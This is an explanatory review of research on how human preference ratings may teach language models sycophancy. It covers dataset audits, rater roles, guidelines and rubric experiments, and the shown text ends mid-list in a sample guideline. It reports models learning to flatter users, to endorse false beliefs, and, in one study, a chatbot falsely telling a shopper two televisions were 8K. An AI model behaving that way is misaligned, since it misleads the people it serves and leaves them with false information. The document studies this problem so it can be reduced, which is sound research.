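Outside raters can be reliable enough for ranking search engines without being reliable enough for preference data. A ranking averages over many judgments, so random disagreements largely cancel out, but training can amplify a small, consistent bias. Judges who are adequate for deciding which of two models is better overall could still teach a model to flatter.

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease asked judges to supply queries from their own recent searches, and compared the owners' judgments with those of people who did not own the query. This design would suit chat answers well. Each judge can be an owner for some queries and an outsider for others, so a study can compare the same people in both roles. That makes it much harder to attribute any difference to education, effort or general generosity.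 A study of validation bias would need queries that include mistaken beliefs the owners really hold.

### Accepted answers and public votes

Question-and-answer sites have for years collected judgments from both the person asking and other members. On Stack Exchange, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted, regardless of how other members voted. The accepted answer is not always the one with the most votes.

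Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used these signals to give reward models some early training before they learned from comparisons of chat answers. They combined both in one score:

score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote total scored −1. Because of the logarithm, the asker's acceptance adds about as much to the score as doubling the votes. An accepted answer with 7 votes scores 4, the same as an answer with 15 votes that the asker did not accept. With 31 votes, the unaccepted answer would score 5 and rank higher.

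The formula is a sensible compromise for learning what good answers look like in general, but it hides disagreement between the asker and the other raters. Suppose someone asks how to train the idle part of their brain and accepts a list of puzzles, while other members vote for an answer that rejects the premise. The scores show only whose preferred answer got the larger number. A researcher would want to keep the two signals separate and look at the questions where they conflict.

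Even then, the comparison would have flaws. Askers may accept the first answer that works, before a better one arrives. Voters can see which answer the asker accepted, which may sway them. Many voters also find the page because they have the same problem, so they are partly askers themselves. This makes their votes more informative when the problem is a broken program, because they may have tried the solution, but when the question is about a popular myth, they may have arrived with the same false belief as the asker.

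### What only the asker can tell

An asker knows what the answer is for, and raters can't work this out by discussing it among themselves. If askers explain the purpose in a note, they should write it before seeing any answers, so that they don't yet have one to defend.

An asker's taste is harder to pass on to an outside rater. People may not know that they find long replies tiresome until they get one, and outsiders who tried to imagine being the user were poor at guessing such reactions. Nothing is a good substitute for the asker's own choice on length, tone and the amount of personal detail. The asker's preference is also usually the right standard for these, as long as a preference for a pleasant tone isn't really a preference for being agreed with.

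The asker can often find out whether the answer worked, but usually not before rating it. On Stack Exchange, someone can run the suggested code before accepting it. In a typical preference dataset, the asker chooses within a minute or two of reading the answers, before sleeping on the advice or sending the email. At that point the asker can only predict whether the answer will work, and may do so no better than a stranger. To learn whether it worked, a developer would have to ask again later, and ask what happened rather than whether the answer was good.

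An outsider can judge a factual claim at least as well as the asker, and better if the asker started out believing something false. The same goes for whether a summary matches its source, whether a program passes its tests, and whether advice about a quarrel considers the other person's side. Outsiders can still be wrong, as when crowdworkers who weren't allowed to look up the false story about NASA's camera filters believed it.

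## What audits of existing preference datasets have found

Researchers can check existing comparisons to see whether the preferred answers sided with the asker more often than the rejected ones did. Three groups have done this, and all three found some tilt toward agreement. The groups disagree about how much it matters, partly because only one checked whether the asker was right.

### What predicts a crowdworker's choice

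Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers rated answers to their own requests. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or funnier, with the option of calling them equal. They then used the features to predict the crowdworker's choice with a logistic regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

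Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ(x) is again 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The model is Bayesian and starts from the assumption that every weight is close to zero, so a feature ends up with a weight far from zero only if many pairs support it.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices on pairs it was not trained on, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With everything else equal, having more of any one feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to at most about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors. It stayed near the top when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or dropped another feature, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better. Truthfulness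 also raised an answer's chance of being chosen.

The condition "everything else equal" matters here. In a mixed pair about the ten percent myth, the answer with the brain exercises gains from matching the user's belief and loses from being less truthful, and the regression adds the two effects. It has no term for their combination, so it can't show whether crowdworkers rewarded agreement less when the belief was false. The feature also covers more than sycophancy. For example, an answer that respects a user's wish for vegetarian recipes also matches the user's preferences.

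### Sympathy and unchallenged premises

An answer can side with the asker without endorsing a specific claim. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for three ways of doing this: validating the asker's feelings or perspective, making suggestions instead of giving clear guidance, and accepting the premise of the question. They call excessive use of these behaviors social sycophancy, because it protects the image people want to have of themselves. GPT-4o labeled each answer for each behavior, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 83 to 88% of the time.

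The researchers first compared preferred and rejected answers to about 1,400 requests for personal advice from PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSys, a collection from the group behind Chatbot Arena. Of the preferred answers, 38% were validating and 58% were indirect, compared with 33% and 54% of the rejected ones. Preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's premise. About two thirds of the requests came from PRISM, where participants judged answers to their own questions. For PRISM and UltraFeedback, the researchers compared only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, so an ordinary pair would probably differ less.

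In a separate sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, preferred and rejected answers accepted the user's premise equally often, 55% of the time. But the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of the sample showed opposite preferences. In the helpfulness part, 79% of preferred answers accepted the premise, compared with 60% of rejected ones, while in the harmlessness part the figures were 31% and 49%. Cheng and colleagues think refusals explain the harmlessness result, since a model that declines to help plan a bank robbery also rejects the premise that it should help.

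The 19-point difference in the helpfulness part is weaker evidence of validation bias than it looks, because many of those premises were probably fine. Someone who asks how to cook pasta for twelve does not want to discuss whether to invite twelve people. GPT-4o judged only whether an answer challenged the premise, not whether it should have. It also didn't judge whether validation was appropriate, as it may be for a grieving person.

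The five-point difference in validation is much smaller than the gap between models and people. On a separate set of advice questions, 72% of the models' answers were validating, compared with 22% of answers written by people. Training could amplify a small preference, but raters also can't reward a plainer answer when both options are sympathetic.

### Checking the claim before judging the answer

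Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader by giving a language model detailed instructions. The grader first identifies each claim the user made and rates how well supported it is, how open the user seems to disagreement, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It then scores the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) through neutral (3) to explicit validation (6). It uses both assessments to decide whether the response agreed inappropriately.

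To check the grader, three of the researchers labeled 299 responses. The grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of them. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the majority did not, so it flags it somewhat too often. On another 99 examples labeled by five experts, the grader matched 93% of the verdicts.

They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 41,783 graded examples. Each choice in Community Alignment involves four answers, so they split it into three pairs, each comparing the chosen answer with one of the others. The table shows how often the preferred answer scored higher or lower for agreeableness than the rejected one. The last column, which is not in the original study, leaves out ties.

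| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap in points | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

### The same numbers without ties

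The gap depends on how often the two answers differ as well as on what raters do when they differ. If t is the share of ties and w is the share of the remaining pairs that the more agreeable answer wins, then

gap = (1 − t)(2w − 1)

HH-RLHF has a larger gap than Chatbot Arena only because it has fewer ties. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it at the same rate in both datasets. Ties explain much less of the difference between these two datasets and Community Alignment. Even with as few ties as HH-RLHF, Community Alignment would have a gap of only 3 points.

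For training, w matters more than the gap, because tied pairs shrink the gap but don't affect what a reward model learns about agreement. The log-odds that the more agreeable answer wins are about +0.35 in HH-RLHF, +0.36 in Chatbot Arena and +0.10 in Community Alignment. In the earlier worked example, log-odds of +0.36 made a model clearly more sycophantic.

These log-odds differ from the mixed-pair bias B because they cover true and contested claims as well as false ones, and because they include pairs in which both answers correct the user but one does so more gently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not hold other qualities equal, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were clearer or more complete. In HH-RLHF, the 59% is fairly close to the 56% that Sharma and colleagues' regression gives for the strongest features with such qualities held equal, but the two studies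 measured different things.

The results also depend on which model grades the pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for their main results and repeated the analysis with two other models, which graded fewer pairs. The shares from those two models, again excluding ties, are as follows.

| Grader | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59% | 59% | 52% |
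| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 56% | 61% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 60% | 56% |

With all three graders, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in every dataset. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Community Alignment is only three or four points below the others. Any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the two answers tied, in only 54 to 61% of pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

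Random grading errors pull these shares toward 50%, so the real preference for agreeable answers may be stronger than it looks. If a grader reversed one in five of the untied pairs at random, a true share of 65% would appear as 59%. Errors that aren't random could raise or lower the shares. For example, a grader that mistook enthusiasm for agreement would count a preference for enthusiastic answers as a preference for agreeable ones.

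### When the asker was wrong

A preference for agreeable answers is a problem mainly when agreement is unwarranted. The next table shows the gap for several kinds of claim, with ties included.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
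| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People in all three datasets favored agreement with valid claims, as they should. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena visitors favored agreement even more strongly (+23.4), while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way (−2.3). Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only that each of these groups has more than 100 pairs. If the Arena group had just over 100, its margin of error would be about 13 points either way, and the preference for agreement would still be clear. The Community Alignment result could easily be chance.

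The low figure for invalid moral claims in HH-RLHF may come from the harmlessness part, where the answer that goes along with a bank robbery counts as the worse one. This would fit the effect of stakes, since the gap in HH-RLHF falls from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes claims, while in Chatbot Arena it rises from 7.8 to 16.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not report the two parts of HH-RLHF separately. If their sample included both, crowdworkers asking for help may have favored agreement more than the overall gap suggests.

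The grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement allow a more direct check. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 6.4%. The gap is only 2.3 points because the grader gave both answers the same verdict in 85% of pairs. When just one answer agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it 58% of the time, compared with 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

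HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena each have more than 2,500 such pairs, so the 58% and 55% are unlikely to be due to chance. In HH-RLHF, people seem to have favored inappropriate agreement almost as much as agreement in general. These shares may be somewhat too high, though. In the check against human labels, people confirmed only 85% of the grader's findings of inappropriate agreement, and the answers it wrongly flagged may have deserved to win.

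People disliked the opposite mistake, challenging a valid claim, even more. When only one answer strongly challenged a valid claim, people chose it 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 41% in HH-RLHF and 39% in Community Alignment. Part of the general preference for agreeable answers is therefore a reasonable dislike of being contradicted when right. A developer who tried to remove the whole preference would also teach the model to argue with people who were right.

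Ties can also distort comparisons between kinds of claim. Among Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, the gap was 3.4 points for valid factual claims and 10.1 points for invalid ones. The gap was wider for invalid claims because the answers differed more often in how much they agreed with the user, not because annotators cared more about agreement when the user was wrong. Without ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the pairs with valid claims and 60% of those with invalid ones. The 60% is rough because the invalid claims supplied only 375 pairs, from about 125 choices, but it suggests that a dataset with almost no overall tilt toward agreement can still have one on factual errors.

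The same annotators leaned the other way on users' contested claims about themselves, choosing the more agreeable answer in only 37% of untied pairs. A single figure for the dataset averages over such differences, and a model trained on the data could learn to flatter people about facts while being needlessly critical of how they see themselves.

The gap in Chatbot Arena also varied with how the user sounded. When users had valid claims, it was 21.8 points if they seemed to want agreement and 13.4 if they seemed open to criticism. When users were wrong but seemed open to criticism, the preference reversed, to −3.5. Askers who rate answers by what they hoped to hear would likely produce this pattern. But an outside rater can also notice a defensive tone and might choose the gentler answer out of courtesy.

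### Why these contrasts can't test the conjecture

Community Alignment, unlike the other two datasets, mixes first-party and third-party labels, so the 59% and the 52% may not show the effect of who rates. Because its conversations lasted two to four turns, at least half of its comparisons were first-party. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not say which turns they graded.

The published totals for Community Alignment don't establish whether the more agreeable answer won more often in first-party pairs than in third-party ones. If half of the untied pairs were first-party, and the more agreeable answer won 59% of them, as in the other datasets, it would have to win only 46% of the third-party pairs to give the overall 52%. That would fit the conjecture that askers reward agreement more than outsiders do. But the overall figure would be the same if the more agreeable answer won 52% of both kinds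 of pair, which would count against the conjecture.

Even a clean split by role would leave many other differences between the datasets:

- HH-RLHF's instructions stressed helpfulness and honesty, and Community Alignment's stressed personal preference.
- *Cultivating Pluralism* counts 115 annotators for HH-RLHF and 3,603 for Community Alignment, where 66% of comparisons were in languages other than English. Chatbot Arena's raters were whoever visited the site.
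- About 92% of the graded examples from HH-RLHF contained factual claims, compared with 59% of those from Community Alignment. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appeared in 37% of the Community Alignment examples and 13% of those from HH-RLHF.
- The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually came from different models. For Community Alignment, the researchers had one model write several answers at once and told it to make them represent diverse values.

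The four answers were written to express different values, so they may differ over tradition or independence while treating the user's claim the same way. That would explain why 70% of the pairs tied. It could also weaken the preference in the remaining pairs, if annotators chose mainly by values and the answers' agreeableness varied by accident.

Language alone does not explain the small gap, since the gap was only 0.7 points even in the English part of Community Alignment. The other differences between the datasets have not been tested in a comparable way. They could be large enough to matter, because HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena differ by 20 points on invalid moral claims even though the person asking is also the person rating in both.

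Community Alignment gives some reason to think that askers' ratings need not strongly favor agreement. But the conjecture is about how askers compare with outsiders under the same conditions, and even if askers favor agreement only slightly, outsiders might favor it less.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative groups of annotators and more diverse answers may better capture people's dislike of inappropriate agreement. Community Alignment, which three of them helped create, has both features. They may well be right, but comparing the datasets can't show which of these features made the difference, or whether another one did.

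None of the three audits included a dataset rated entirely by people other than the askers. UltraFeedback's outside rater was GPT-4, and the dataset supplied only 99 of the advice requests in *ELEPHANT*. Running the Meta grader on HelpSteer3-Preference would add human outside raters. But those raters followed written guidelines and could search the web, so a smaller tilt in their labels might not be due to their being outsiders.

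### Does human feedback reward flattery?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preference judgments probably contribute to sycophancy, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference datasets reward its social forms. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their own results weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They describe the preference for agreement as weak, different in each dataset, and often largest where agreement is appropriate. They also think the instructions given to AI judges are another plausible source of sycophancy.

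They are right that a general preference for agreeable answers is poor evidence of a preference for flattery. Neither of the earlier audits separated warranted from unwarranted agreement, and raters' dislike of needless challenges shows why that separation matters. But the preference looks "weak" partly because the count includes ties. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when only one answer contained inappropriate agreement, people chose that answer more often than not. A reward model could learn from those choices however many ties there were.

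Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when a dataset rewards agreement because the users' claims are valid, a model can still learn to associate agreement with reward. In the idealized theory, a reward model scores each prompt separately, so rewarding agreement with the student who wants to sleep before an exam doesn't affect the score for agreeing with the ten percent myth. A real reward model has to generalize from the prompts it has seen, and agreement may be easier to detect than whether the user is right.

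Only Sharma and colleagues examined how this kind of data affects models' behavior, and their results were mixed. They used the Claude 2 reward model, which had learned partly from the HH-RLHF comparisons. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise a text because the user liked it and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when they used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often and were less influenced by answers that users suggested.

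If the reward model had rewarded all flattery equally, the results should not have differed so much. But it also favored truth less strongly than it could have. When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before each conversation, the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers.

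## Rater guidelines that give credit for disagreement

Asking for truthful answers changed which answers the Claude 2 reward model preferred, without retraining. Written guidelines might have a similar effect on people. They can change the question a rater answers, the role the rater takes, and how much weight the rater gives a correction relative to a kinder answer.

The question raters are asked matters because many of them have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of behavioral research showing that people often form a preference on the spot from cues in the question, and that two people can read the same question differently. When they removed the least consistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings concerned harm, but a rater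 choosing between the brain exercises and the correction also has a vague question to answer. "Which answer is better?" could mean which one the rater would enjoy, which one the asker would be grateful for, or which one is accurate.

### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can play, which developers seldom spell out. In extension, raters choose as the designers would. A typical question is "Which best fits company policy?", and the designers can overrule any choice they disagree with. In evidence, raters help the designers find something out, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. A typical question is "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" In authority, a group of raters decides what the system should do because it represents the wider population, much as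 a legislature does. Its decision counts even if the designers think it is mistaken.

Whether validation bias is an error depends on the raters' role. Raters who extend the designers' judgment make an error when they reward flattery that the designers would have rejected, and the designers can fix this by stating a rule and checking choices against their own labels. Raters who supply evidence make an error when they favor a false answer, whatever the designers wanted. But if raters hold authority and prefer to hear that they are right, their preference is hard to call an error, and a developer who discards their choices of flattering answers takes that authority back.

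For a question of fact, such as whether people use only ten percent of their brains, the evidence role fits best. Coyne gives the example of a medication dose, where the designers have no special knowledge and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Raters of such questions should have relevant knowledge, and their agreement is a reasonable sign of quality, though it can't reveal a mistake they share.

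For matters of taste, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral, Coyne favors extension, perhaps combined with evidence about what customers like, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk. This seems to give the company too much say when the answer is for one person. None of the three roles quite describes an asker who says that a reply was too long for them. In the authority role, annotators get to decide because they represent a population, and Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any such authority. The asker has a simpler claim to decide, because they have to read the reply.

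A plan combines several kinds of question. Suppose the asker intends to do an hour of brain exercises every night before an exam, and to sleep less to make room. The effect on their recall is a factual matter, and an informed outsider can supply evidence about it. The asker decides whether passing the exam is worth the tired evenings. The third question is whether the model should mention possible problems with the plan when the asker only wanted a timetable. This is a choice about the product, which raters could make by extending the designers' policy. A single question about which answer is better merges all three, so the asker's legitimate say over their own goals can be wrongly extended to the facts.

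Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgments on each dimension, with raters, instructions and checks suited to it. Someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts, as Coyne acknowledges, but raters also weight the dimensions when they make a single overall choice, and that weighting is hidden.

Political claims are the hardest case for this scheme. Coyne would use the authority role to decide whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, while accepting that the question has an objective answer. On this view, raters could establish that an asker's claim is false, and a representative group could still decide that the model should decline to discuss it. If guideline writers always rewarded correction, they would be making that decision without consulting the group.

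### What published guidelines say about false premises

The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, tell raters that if a question rests on a false premise, "the response that addresses such mistake or uncertainty should generally be preferred". Raters also had a checkbox for responses that should have addressed a false premise, a mistake or an ambiguity. They could tick it only if the omission made the response confusing or misleading, and not if the response followed a natural reading of the prompt. Without this restriction, a rater might penalize a response for ignoring a mistake that made no difference.

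For the request to wake up the idle ninety percent, these rules favor the correction. But they come under correctness, which ranks second among the criteria, after overall helpfulness. A top score for helpfulness requires a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". A rater who thinks the user wanted a better memory will choose the response that recommends sleep and spaced practice, but one who thinks the user wanted a set of exercises might not. The guidelines have no separate rating for warmth, so a rater can reward kindness only through overall helpfulness, where it can outweigh correctness.

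Wang and colleagues also told raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the rule on false premises had no effect on many of the questions where a false belief could do harm.

In its InstructGPT guidelines, OpenAI put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness only for the final evaluations. Coyne classes the project as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Yet in its general instruction to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", OpenAI didn't tell contractors whose sense of those words to use. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

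For Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from 2022, the researchers asked raters whether answers broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Raters can use a rule like this to penalize a bad answer, but not to credit an answer for correcting the asker. The table compares these guidelines with two others described earlier.

| Guidelines | Relevant instruction | Likely effect on the brain-exercise pair |
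|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labels | Helpfulness before truthfulness | Could favor either answer |
| InstructGPT, final evaluations | Truthfulness first; refute false premises | Favors the correction |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | Do not reward false statements | Favors the correction if the rater knows the claim is false |
| Sparrow, the rules that Coyne quotes | Nothing on false premises | None |
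| HelpSteer3-Preference | Generally prefer the response that addresses a false premise | Usually favors the correction |
| Community Alignment | Follow your own preferences | Depends on the rater |

The guidelines that mention false premises cover the opposite mistake, disputing a true claim, in much less detail. A HelpSteer3 rater could mark down an answer that makes this mistake because it contains incorrect information, but no rule specifically warns against needless disagreement.

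### Experiments with instructions to models

The largest controlled test of such wording used AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took 3,602 values that AI models express in real conversations and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They had Claude Opus write two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing it and one prioritizing its opposite, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. Opus still wrote in the rubric emphasizing social harmony that the judge should favor responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The opposite rubric rewarded willingness to disagree and correct.

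They then trained a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote eight answers, a larger model scored them from 1 to 5 under the rubric, and training favored the answers that scored above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, they tested each copy on the same 3,328 messages, using a different grader that did not see the rubric. Models trained with the emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the suppressed rubrics. The emphasized version had the higher rate for all 20 values, with the largest gap, 6 points, for supportiveness.

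A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time. Rewarding these values raised that rate by about two points, and rewarding their opposites lowered it by only about one. This split is rough because the neutral figure comes from a single training run and has a margin of error of more than a point either way. Still, telling a judge to reward correction left most of the inappropriate agreement in place. The gap rose from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500, so it might have kept growing with more training.

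The researchers chose the 20 values to produce an effect, so the values were not typical. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasizing some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and emphasizing others reduced it. For example, models agreed less when "intellectual objectivity" or "realistic expectations" was emphasized. Both rubrics included instructions to reward correcting the user's errors or unrealistic assumptions, so the effect probably depended on the conduct that the text rewarded.

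Sharma and colleagues changed the instruction without training a new reward model. They began each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored with a user turn asking for truthful answers and an assistant turn acknowledging the request. With these turns, the reward model consistently chose less sycophantic answers from the same sets of up to 32 than it did without them.

They also ran a harder test, in which a model told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of their 266 misconceptions. The request again helped somewhat but left much room for improvement. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer chosen by the ordinary reward model still endorsed the falsehood about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always picked a truthful answer when there was one. Truthful answers were therefore usually available, but the reward model often failed to pick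 them.

The request may have worked because it stated what the user wanted. A reward model that gives high scores to whatever pleases the user will give a high score to a correction if the user has just asked for one. Developers could try the same approach with human raters by telling them to assume that the asker would want to know about a mistake. Raters who want to be courteous to the asker would then have a reason to choose the correction. This instruction would do little about self-agreement, since a rater who believes the myth sees no mistake.

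### Experiments with instructions to people

Both of those experiments tested instructions to models. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigned people to judge the same chat answers under guidelines with or without credit for correction. Coyne also lists the effect of instructions on annotators as still needing empirical work. The nearest evidence comes from a video-game-like task, advice on self-discipline, and simulated shopping.

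In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short clips from a game and asked which path they preferred. In the game, a car earns 50 points for reaching a destination and one for each coin it collects, and loses one for each move. A rater can sensibly judge the clips in at least two ways, by adding up the points the car earned during the clip or by adding up how much each move lowered the best total score still within reach. The second measure, called regret, can favor a car that has earned less so far but made better decisions.

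The researchers randomly assigned people to learn one of these standards or neither, with ten people in each group and 50 pairs per person. Both kinds of training made choices fit the intended standard significantly better. Everyone knew what the points were worth, so the training changed how people turned their goals into choices, not the goals themselves. A guideline on correction would have to do roughly the same thing, teaching raters who want to be kind to the asker that an accurate answer is the better way to help.

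The training worked less well when people had to apply it to a second game, about a spaceship. Those who had learned to add up points still did so, but those who had learned the harder regret standard chose much like people without training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some standards in some settings. Chat raters meet a new subject with every prompt, so these results favor giving them a short rule with practice over a long document. However, the raters in this experiment never had to check whether a claim was true.

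A guideline could also ask raters to think further ahead. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, recruited 161 people who give advice at work, such as teachers, coaches and human resources staff. These raters read posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and ranked four replies to each, two from forum users and one each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ranked the replies first by overall quality, then by long-term benefit after imagining the poster following each reply for several months.

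GPT-4o and GPT-5 did about equally well in the first ranking. In the second, both widened their lead over the forum users, and GPT-4o ranked above GPT-5, though not by a statistically significant margin. In a follow-up with 49 raters and edited replies, a forum reply that a model had polished ranked best overall, while an edited GPT-4o reply ranked best for long-term benefit.

So the same people can rank the same advice differently when the question changes. But everyone answered the long-term question second, and ranking the replies again might have changed some choices even with the same question. The result also gives little reason to expect that asking about the long term would reduce flattery. The raters had judged GPT-4o slightly more focused on pleasing the person than GPT-5, and when asked the long-term question they, if anything, favored GPT-4o. Someone who thinks encouragement helps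 people stick to a plan may see encouragement as a long-term benefit.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, took a different approach and showed the rater what happened next. They argue that immediate ratings reward an answer for raising the rater's hopes. Their method replaces the first of these quantities with the second:

immediate rating ≈ expected benefit, given what the rater believes after reading the answer

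hindsight rating ≈ expected benefit, given an outcome simulated without reference to the answer's claims

In one setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who can't see the full list of product features. For hindsight ratings, the rater judges the conversation after the shopper has decided what to buy and a language model has simulated the result. Training on immediate ratings made the chatbot more satisfying but less useful. For example, it learned to tell a shopper who needed an 8K television that two models had this resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, it learned to say that none did, and both satisfaction and usefulness rose.

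The rater in these training runs was a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model, so the runs do not show that human raters would respond the same way. In a separate study, people using the hindsight-trained chatbot made better choices and were more satisfied, but they were testing it after its training had finished.

The method is also better suited to questions about televisions than to questions about myths. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do not give the chatbot an incentive to mislead, because nothing it says can change the simulated outcome. That protects against persuasion, but a simulator that reproduced the ten percent myth could still report that the exercises had activated the unused ninety percent of the brain, and the wrong answer would be rated higher.

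Guidelines could also have raters state their reasons before they choose. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, and recommends requiring explicit criteria before a choice. For a mixed pair, a rater could first record whether the asker's claim is true. This would make it harder to choose the pleasant answer and justify it afterward, and would leave a record that developers could check. Whether it reduces validation bias remains untested.

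Telling raters why they are rating may matter too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their choices will shape a system, to teach it the norms they want it to follow. A rater who would enjoy the brain exercises might choose the correction if told that the choice will affect what a model tells millions of people.

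### The risk of teaching contrariness

The main objection to rewarding disagreement is that a model may learn to disagree with everyone. If raters repeatedly prefer corrections, the reward model could give high scores to responses that merely sound like corrections, such as those that open with "Actually" or list caveats, even when the user is right.

The rubric experiment can't rule this out. Every claim in its test messages was false, contested or unverifiable, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not count a challenge to a valid claim as inappropriate agreement, so a model that disputed everything would have had a perfect score. Some of the suppressed rubrics rewarded disagreement only with mistakes, such as one favoring responses that "express disagreement when the user is wrong". Others had no such limit, including one favoring responses that "do not accept their narrative at face value",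 which would reward doubting an honest account of a bad day at work.

An example with invented numbers shows why the condition matters. Suppose that without any guideline, the agreeing answer wins 59% of comparisons when the asker's claim is false and 75% when it is true. One guideline raises the disagreeing answer's log-odds of winning by 1, whether or not the claim is true. Another gives the same increase to the answer that agrees with a true claim or disagrees with a false one.

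| Guideline (invented numbers) | Agreeing answer wins, claim false | Agreeing answer wins, claim true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 75% |
| Credit for any disagreement | 35% | 52% |
| Credit for treating the claim correctly | 35% | 89% |
| The same, but raters misjudge one claim in four | 46% | 80% |

Both guidelines reduce agreement with false claims equally. But under the first, raters hardly care whether an answer supports or disputes the student who rightly wants to sleep before an exam. A reward model trained on their choices would score an answer that argues with the student almost as high as one that agrees.

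The last row shows that if credit depends on the truth, raters have to know the truth. If 70% of them believed the ten percent myth, the guideline would raise the agreeing answer's share on that question from 59% to 66%, because most raters, following the guideline in good faith, would reward the false claim. With these numbers, the guideline does more harm than good once about 54% of raters misjudge a false claim. Guidelines that give credit for disagreement therefore need to let raters look things up.

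The data must also include true claims. If developers collect comparisons only on misconceptions, the two guidelines produce identical labels, and a reward model can't learn when not to disagree. It would learn this from pairs in which one answer needlessly disputes a true claim.

Tone is a separate problem. The suppressed rubric for courtesy rewarded corrections "without softening language", so a model trained on it could learn to be rude as well as accurate. A guideline can require corrections without requiring bluntness. One of the randomly chosen rubrics in the same study is closer to what is needed, since it rewards praise and criticism in proportion to what the content merits and penalizes responses that invent either for the sake of balance.

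### A sample guideline

The following wording combines these ideas. Nobody has tested it.

1. Before reading the answers, write down any claim by the asker that a good answer depends on. Look it up, and mark it true, false or unknown. If the asker is only using the claim, for example in a story, go to step 3.
2. Use the table to compare how the answers treat the claim.
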